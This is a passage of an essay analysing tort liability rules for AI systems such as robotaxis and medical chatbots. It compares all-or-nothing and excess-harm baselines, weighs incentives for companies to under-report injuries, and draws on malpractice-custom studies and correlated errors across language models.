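The remedy is to count crashes that happen soon after the software stops driving. NHTSA uses a window of 30 seconds, whereas Tesla's own safety figures use five. If a car drifts toward a barrier, hands control to the driver and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts against the system only under NHTSA's rule. The longer window also includes some crashes that have nothing to do with the software. For example, a driver might switch it off at the end of a freeway and crash while running a red light 20 seconds later.

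Timing is a poor guide to whether a medical chatbot is responsible for an injury. A developer could have the chatbot end every answer by advising the user to see a doctor, then blame users who didn't go. A court would have to determine whether the chatbot's advice contributed to the injury, which is harder than measuring how much time passed.

A company can also restart its record by releasing a new version. Suppose the baseline allows eight injuries a year and a company's system causes 16 on average. A cautious court might hold the company liable only if a system at the baseline would have less than a 5% chance of causing at least as many injuries. If the court judged the whole year together, the company would be liable about 73% of the time. If a new version came out every three months and the court judged each one separately, the company would be liable for any given version only about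 21% of the time.

Permanently combining the records of all versions has the opposite problem, since an old safe record can hide a dangerous update. A reasonable compromise is for a new version to inherit its predecessor's record until it has enough exposure of its own, although a company that fixed a fault would then have to wait for full credit.

Outsiders can't check whether a company has manipulated the baseline if they don't know which software version was running. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts the software version and crash description as confidential business information in nearly all of its public driver-assistance reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

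### Harms that nobody looks for

A company could avoid discovering injuries instead of hiding them. Ramakrishnan argues that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find helps plaintiffs prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. This is especially worrying for AI because the companies have much of the expertise needed to understand the risks.

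A relative performance standard could give companies a stronger incentive to avoid discovering injuries. Suppose the baseline allows a company 50 injuries, it knows of exactly 50, and the average loss is $100,000. Discovering one more would cost it $5.1 million under an all-or-nothing rule, which makes it pay for all 51 injuries, but only $100,000 under an excess-harm rule, which makes it pay just for the injury above the baseline.

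A peer baseline can penalize the company that looks hardest for injuries. Suppose three companies with equal exposure each injure 100 people. A finds all 100 cases, while B and C find 70 each. Under a leave-one-out baseline, each company is compared with the average of the other two. A is compared with 70 and pays for 30 injuries, while B and C are compared with 85 and pay nothing.

### Logs, audits and penalties

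Required logging would help most with attribution. A log could record which version was running, what it did and when a human took over. For chatbots, logging would reduce privacy, because the logs would contain people's medical questions. Logging is also difficult when a developer releases a model for anyone to run on their own computers. Ramakrishnan notes that such a release makes it harder for victims of misuse to prove which model was involved, so liability can give a developer a reason to choose the riskier form of release.

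An audit can detect unreported injuries by checking only a sample. Suppose a company has left 20 of its 100 injuries off its list. If an auditor picks ten of the 100 at random from hospital records and checks them against the list, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will be missing. This works well for car crashes but less well for bad medical advice, because a hospital may never learn that a patient had consulted a chatbot. Auditors also need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

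Common definitions are cheaper, and NHTSA has imposed them for cars through an order under existing law. But according to a Federal Register notice, only companies served with the order must report. The order also collects crash reports without the matching mileage, so its data alone can't produce a crash rate.

Penalties must outweigh the gain from misreporting. If hiding one injury saves a company $5.1 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, the penalty must exceed $25.5 million. Cruise's fine of $500,000 would be far too small. Under an excess-harm rule, hiding the same injury saves only $100,000, so a penalty just over $500,000 would be enough. This is a strong practical argument for the excess-harm rule, because no regulator can expect to catch every omission.

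Courts can already order a company to produce the logs it has, and lying to a federal investigation is already a crime. But a general duty to keep logs, admit auditors and report injuries from medical chatbots in a standard way would most likely need legislation. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that injure someone after failing to look for and disclose that kind of harm, or failing to employ independent investigators, and these would most likely need legislation too. Ramakrishnan doubts that even extra damages would fully overcome developers' incentive not to look for harm, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

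## Do comparative standards pull everyone toward the average?

Even if every company reports its injuries honestly, a relative performance standard may give companies that already beat the baseline little reason to improve. Suppose the baseline is 4 crashes per million miles and the average crash does $100,000 of harm. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a company whose cars crash 4.2 times per million miles pays $420,000 for every million miles they drive, while a company at 3.9 pays nothing. The first company would therefore save $420,000 by improving to 3.9, though this would prevent only $30,000 of harm. Improving further, from 3.9 to 2, would prevent another $190,000 of harm but would not reduce what the company pays.

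An excess-harm rule removes the jump at the baseline. If L is the average loss per crash, the company pays, for each million miles,

L × max(0, r − b)

so the company at 4.2 owes $20,000. Each crash it prevents saves it the full $100,000 until its rate reaches 4, and after that it saves nothing. A legislature could keep the incentive going by also rewarding companies below the baseline. The payment would then be L × (r − b), and a company at 2 would receive $200,000.

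### How safe would a company choose to be?

That depends on what safety costs. Suppose a company must spend $400,000 / r per million miles to reach a crash rate of r, so a rate of 4 costs $100,000, a rate of 2 costs $200,000 and a rate of 1 costs $400,000. The total cost to everyone, safety spending plus harm, is lowest at a rate of 2. The table shows the rate that would cost the company least under each rule.

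| Baseline | All-or-nothing rule | Excess-harm rule | Excess-harm rule with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a lenient baseline of 4, the company stops at 4 unless it can earn a reward. With a baseline of 1.25, it spends too much on prevention. Getting from 2 to 1.25 costs an extra $120,000 and prevents only $75,000 of harm, but the company does it because the all-or-nothing rule frees it from all damages once it reaches the baseline. A baseline of 0.8 would cost so much to reach that the company doesn't try, and pays for every crash instead.

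The excess-harm rule never makes a company spend more on preventing a crash than the crash would cost. A legislature that uses this rule but is unsure where to set the baseline would therefore do better to set it too low than too high.

The legal scholars Cooter and Porat (2007) give the general theory in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*. They define excessive harm as harm beyond the *optimal* amount, which is what would remain after every precaution worth its cost. A company that must pay for its own harm above that amount has an incentive to take those precautions, and it pays nothing if it does. An industry's average has no particular connection to the optimal amount, so the theory gives little support to using that average as the baseline.

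Their target is also a total amount of harm, whereas a baseline is a rate. In an example from the 2005 working version, a factory's smoke does 150 units of harm. Precautions costing 15 would prevent 30 units, and cutting production at a cost of 10 would prevent another 20. Under negligence, the factory takes the precautions but doesn't cut production, and the harm is 120. If it has to pay for harm above 100, it does both. A robotaxi company judged by its crash rate would have no such reason to limit its driving. At exactly 4 crashes per million miles, it could double its mileage and its crashes without owing anything. The extra driving adds no crashes overall if it replaces equally dangerous human driving, but it does add them if the new passengers would have taken the train.

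Cooter and Porat would add a tax on taking part in the activity, equal to the harm that a well-run factory still causes. A per-mile charge would do the same for robotaxis.

They are wary of rewards for beating the target, but they object to a scheme that bases each company's reward on everyone's results. If five companies each received $100,000 for every crash the group prevented, together they would gain $500,000 per crash and could profit by spending far too much on safety. A reward for a company's own results doesn't have this flaw, but somebody has to pay for it, which is also what stops courts from copying Shleifer's rule.

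### Luck gives companies a reason to leave a margin

The analysis so far assumes that the company knows exactly what its crash rate will be. In practice, a fleet with an underlying rate just below the baseline will exceed the baseline in some years by chance. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles a year, so the baseline allows it 40 crashes, and crashes happen independently.

| Underlying crashes per million miles | Average yearly harm | Average damages, all-or-nothing | Average damages, excess-harm |
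|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4 million | $2.1 million | $250,000 |
| 3.5 | $3.5 million | $770,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $3 million | $140,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $2 million | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

A company at the baseline now has a strong reason to get safer under the all-or-nothing rule. Going from 4 to 3 saves it almost $2 million a year, about twice the cost of the harm this prevents. Under the excess-harm rule, the same improvement saves it only about $240,000. Below 3, neither rule gives much incentive, although going from 3 to 2 would prevent as much harm as going from 4 to 3.

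Luck matters even more if the baseline is the average of many similar companies. Without luck, they could all stay at 4 crashes per million miles, or at 10, because none would exceed the average. Because of luck, roughly half exceed it each year, and each company can improve its chances by being a little safer than the rest. When they all improve, the average falls and they have to improve again. With the safety costs above and 10 million miles a year each, the companies would stop at about 1.4 crashes per million miles under the all-or-nothing rule and 2.8 under the excess-harm rule, compared with the ideal rate of 2.

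This calculation assumes that the companies know the odds and don't collude. It suggests that a peer-average standard need not keep an industry at its initial level of care, but also that the industry may settle at the wrong level.

### What the law of custom suggests

Courts have long judged some defendants by what others in their field do. Choi thinks malpractice law's deference to professional custom suits work that is essential to society and on which experts disagree. AI isn't yet essential, so Choi would hold its developers strictly liable for now and consider the professional standard later, for matters that still depend on expert judgment.

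Some courts once treated custom as decisive, according to Hurwitz and Lu. Ordinary negligence law has given it less weight since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat case in which Judge Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Medical malpractice law is moving in the same direction. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, finalized a restatement of it. Under the restatement, custom informs the standard of care but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. Peters (2024), who advised the drafters, defends the new standard and argues that juries can apply it responsibly.

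The restatement would still let doctors defend themselves by showing that they followed a practice guideline, but wouldn't let patients use a guideline in the same way to prove negligence. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object to this one-sided protection. A relative performance standard would at least work in both directions, since the same baseline would protect companies that meet it and make those that fall short liable.

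### Does comparison discourage new methods?

*Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that reliance on custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology. In the law review site Jotwell's account of how this applies to medicine, a doctor who tries a new treatment departs from custom, and if the patient is hurt, that departure can make the doctor look unreasonable even if the treatment was the better choice.

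A relative performance standard avoids part of this problem, because a new method that works lowers the company's crash rate. But the company can't be sure the method works until it releases the software.

Suppose a company's vehicles crash 3.9 times per million miles and the baseline is 4. The company has written an update with an 80% chance of cutting its rate to 2.5 and a 20% chance of raising it to 5. On average, the update would reduce the rate to 3, preventing almost a quarter of the crashes. But under the all-or-nothing rule, the company's expected damages would rise from nothing to $100,000 per million miles. Under the excess-harm rule, they would rise to $20,000. Only strict liability would reward the company for the update, by cutting its expected damages from $390,000 to $300,000.

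The company could reduce the risk by trying the update in a few cars and withdrawing it if crashes increased. This would work well for minor crashes but poorly for deaths, which are too rare to show up in a small trial.

Some evidence suggests that custom delays new methods in medicine. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026) describes research by Mushinski and Zahran on vaginal births after an earlier cesarean in the United States from 1990 to 2002. The obstetricians' professional body changed its guidance on these births. Some states judged doctors by local custom and others by national custom, which tends to change only after strong evidence accumulates. Doctors under a national standard were less likely to adopt an innovation before it became standard practice, and more likely to adopt it afterwards.

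So custom slowed the pioneers and then pushed everyone else to catch up. A baseline made from results might slow pioneers less, because a company wouldn't have to wait for others to approve its method, but it would put similar pressure on the laggards.

### Can caution raise the standard?

*Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, by the legal scholar James Gibson, made nearly the opposite argument to Parchomovsky and Stein's in the same year. Doctors can't be sure what a court will require, so cautious ones do a little more than they think necessary, such as ordering an extra test. Others copy them, the test becomes customary, and courts begin to require it. Cautious doctors then add something else. On this account, the customary level of care keeps rising even though nobody decided that the extra care was worth its cost.

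The history of X-rays fits this pattern fairly well. Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895, and much of the medical profession at first saw them as more of a toy than a useful tool. But by 1897 American courts were admitting X-ray images as evidence. Surgeons soon read advice to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly for their own protection. Hurwitz and Lu report that X-rays then became standard practice, partly because of their value in litigation.

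The companies that try to stay slightly below a falling average crash rate are in much the same position as Gibson's doctors. Both respond to uncertainty by leaving a margin, and those margins become the next standard. But a useless precaution doesn't lower a company's crash rate, whereas a doctor can add a useless test and still comply with custom. A standard based on crash rates should therefore produce less waste than one based on customary precautions, though an all-or-nothing rule can still lead companies to spend too much on precautions.

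Gibson's ratchet can operate alongside Parchomovsky and Stein's tax on innovators. Adding a familiar precaution to the usual ones carries little legal risk, much less than replacing the usual method with a new one. An industry could therefore become steadily more cautious without becoming more inventive.

### What happened when states changed the comparison

The best direct evidence comes from American states that changed which doctors a malpractice defendant is compared with. States traditionally compared a doctor with others in the same area, but most moved to a national standard in the second half of the 20th century. Because medical practice varied widely between regions, the change held doctors in some states to a very different legal standard than before.

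Michael Frakes used these reforms to test whether doctors follow the legal standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) looked at how often doctors used treatments and diagnostic procedures. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its rates and the national ones shrank by 30% to 50%. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) found a similar convergence in counties' surgery rates, especially in rural counties.

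Doctors seem to move toward the average when the law compares them with it, but the 2013 study found no associated change in patients' health. That isn't very surprising, because a region that performs more cesareans than average isn't necessarily treating its patients better or worse.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, therefore measured whether the quality of care rose in states with poor care when the national standard required more of their doctors, and whether it fell in states with good care when the standard required less.

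In the 2015 working version, Frakes and Jena used hospital records from 1977 to 2005, a period in which about 16 states changed their rule. They compared each state before and after the change, allowing for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They also divided the states by whether their care started out better or worse than the national average.

Their measures included hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, and admissions that good outpatient care should have prevented, such as those for a ruptured appendix. They also counted serious tears during childbirth and avoidable complications of delivery. The table gives the changes their estimates imply, adjusted for state, patient and hospital characteristics.

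| Measure (lower is better) | States that started with worse care | States that started with better care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, selected conditions | −7% | +9% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −37% | −1% |
| Serious tears in childbirth | −27% | −8% |
| Avoidable delivery complications | −34% | +3% |

These figures are still large, though smaller than those in the working version, which reports changes in logarithms as percentages without converting them. In the early years, tear rates in the high-rate states with local standards averaged 68% above the national rate, and Frakes and Jena estimate that the reform closed about half of that gap.

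On most measures, then, care improved in the states that had been behind and changed little in the states that had been ahead. Regression to the mean, which made hospitals look better after an unlucky year, probably doesn't explain all of this, because it should also have made the better states look worse. The evidence is weakest for deaths, where the estimated rise in the states with better care is about as large as the fall elsewhere, although the published article reports no evidence of deterioration. When the analysis also allows each state its own long-term trend, the improvements in deaths and tears are no longer statistically significant, but those in avoidable admissions and delivery complications still are.

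The study also examined caps on damages for pain and suffering, which nearly 30 states have adopted. If the threat of damages had been keeping care good, a cap should have made it worse. The effects were small and statistically insignificant. Frakes and Jena suggest that most doctors already want to follow custom, so lowering the penalty for departing from it changes little. They compare adopting the national standard to changing the speed limit, and adopting a cap to changing the fine.

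The evidence suggests that, under a relative performance standard, where the legislature sets the baseline matters more than how heavily it penalizes companies for exceeding it. It also suggests that a comparative rule can improve the worst performers without making the best ones worse, but it doesn't show that the rule improves the best. The states that were ahead didn't improve on the whole, and the rule gave them no new legal reason to.

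Companies might also be quicker than doctors to take advantage of a lenient baseline, because an AI company saves money on every release by testing its updates less thoroughly, while a doctor in a good hospital gains little by treating patients worse. But an AI company that paid its own damages might also respond more strongly than doctors to the threat of liability, since malpractice insurance pays most of what doctors owe, usually at a premium that doesn't depend on the individual doctor's record.

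### What could keep the leaders improving?

A baseline that falls as rivals improve gives a company a reason to stay ahead. Suppose the baseline starts at 4 and falls by 10% a year. A company that stays at 3.9 will be above it within a year, and under the all-or-nothing rule will then owe $390,000 per million miles. If the company gets down to 2 instead, it will stay below the baseline for more than six years. In a fast-moving industry, this could be a strong incentive, even though the improvement saves nothing in the year the company makes it.

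A comparative standard pushes a company to improve only if the company expects others to improve. An industry leader that doesn't expect its rivals to improve can stop improving.

Reputation is another incentive to prevent harm, but mostly harm that customers suffer themselves and can see. Few people can tell whether one medical chatbot misses a rare illness more often than another.

Liability insurance wouldn't solve this. An insurer can charge safer companies less, but it pays only what a company would owe, so a fair premium wouldn't include harm that the law excuses. The premium would follow the damages in the earlier table of lucky and unlucky years. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the premium for 10 million miles would be about $770,000 at a crash rate of 3.5 and $140,000 at a rate of 3. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 would prevent $1 million of harm but reduce the premium by at most $140,000.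 Insurance would still turn an uncertain loss into a regular bill, which managers may take more seriously.

Insurance would give a much stronger incentive if it covered victims regardless of the baseline and its price were based on the company's own record. But it would revive the worry that strict liability would keep useful systems off the market.

### When stricter liability slows safety down

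The economists Dawid and Muehlheusser modeled that worry formally in 2022. In their model, a single company sells self-driving cars, sets their price and pays for safety improvements over time. Stricter liability can slow the overall gain in safety because it holds back adoption of the cars.

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and self-driving cars have 2. If self-driving cars do 40% of the driving, the overall rate is 3.2 crashes per million miles. Now suppose stricter liability lowers the self-driving cars' rate to 1.5 but also raises their price, so that they do only 20% of the driving. The overall rate rises to 3.5, even though the self-driving cars are safer.

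This is perhaps the best argument for excusing companies whose systems beat a human baseline. Its strength depends on how much liability adds to the price. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, including those that other drivers caused. If each cost $100,000, strict liability for all of them would add about seven cents a mile. That seems unlikely to send many passengers back to driving themselves, so liability would probably have little effect on the adoption of robotaxis with a record like Waymo's.

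It could be much larger for a medical chatbot that charges little or nothing for each answer. If one answer in 100,000 led to an injury costing $100,000, strict liability would cost the developer an average of a dollar per answer, and the developer might well stop answering medical questions.

The company in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model is also a monopolist, so no rival can take its customers if it neglects safety. The whole argument assumes the AI system is safer than what it replaces. If the system is more dangerous, liability that slows its spread prevents harm.

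### Mistakes that every model makes

A peer baseline can also keep an industry at a poor standard even if no company chooses to stop improving. A flaw shared by all the systems raises the baseline along with each system's failure rate, as when three robotaxi companies bought the same faulty pedestrian detector. Language models can share a flaw without sharing a supplier.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the mistakes of more than 350 models coincide. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated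 errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

Models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, and people fall for such answers too. Sometimes the official answer is itself wrong, and the models may be agreeing on the right one. The 60% also covers only cases where both models fail and doesn't measure how often that happens, and errors on a multiple-choice test don't injure anyone. Still, if the most accurate models have the most similar errors, progress alone won't solve the problem.

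A peer baseline may become less useful as developers fix the mistakes unique to their own systems. Suppose each of several medical chatbots harms 4 patients per 100,000, 1 because of a mistake they all make and 3 because of mistakes of its own. If developers reduce that 3 to 0.5, the shared mistake causes two-thirds of the remaining harm. The chatbots are much safer than before, but comparing them with one another can't detect most of the harm they still do.

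Shared errors also make it harder to count the harm. Kim and colleagues found that they affect how one model grades another's answers. A regulator that used a model to look for bad advice in millions of conversations might miss the bad advice that the model would also have given.

Cooter and Porat's main proposal would deal with shared flaws better than a peer baseline does. They designed it for cases where the authorities can measure the total harm but not who caused it, such as river pollution. If five factories together discharge 600 units when the target is 500, each must pay for all 100 excess units.

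Suppose five chatbot developers had a joint target of 100 injuries a year, and a shared flaw raised the total to 150. Each would owe damages for all 50 extra injuries, or $5 million if the average loss was $100,000. A developer that fixed its own chatbot and prevented 10 injuries would save $1 million, equal to the harm it prevented. If it also told the others how to fix theirs, it would save the full $5 million. Under a peer baseline, helping its rivals could make its own position worse.

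One objection is that a careful developer would have to pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Cooter and Porat reply that rational companies would meet the target, so nobody would pay. That is too optimistic for AI, where a system can have a new flaw that nobody expected. They also say the rule is practical only if there aren't too many companies and the authorities can calculate the optimal amount of harm. There are few enough leading AI developers, but nobody knows how many injuries the best possible set of medical chatbots would cause.

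Negligence law, by contrast, lets a plaintiff challenge a flaw shared by a whole industry. Hurwitz and Lu recall that car manufacturers once argued that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary. Even when every manufacturer left them out, a plaintiff could argue, following Hand, that the whole industry should have fitted them. Someone hurt by a mistake common to every chatbot could likewise argue that developers should have run a cheap test that would have caught it, even if none of them ever had.
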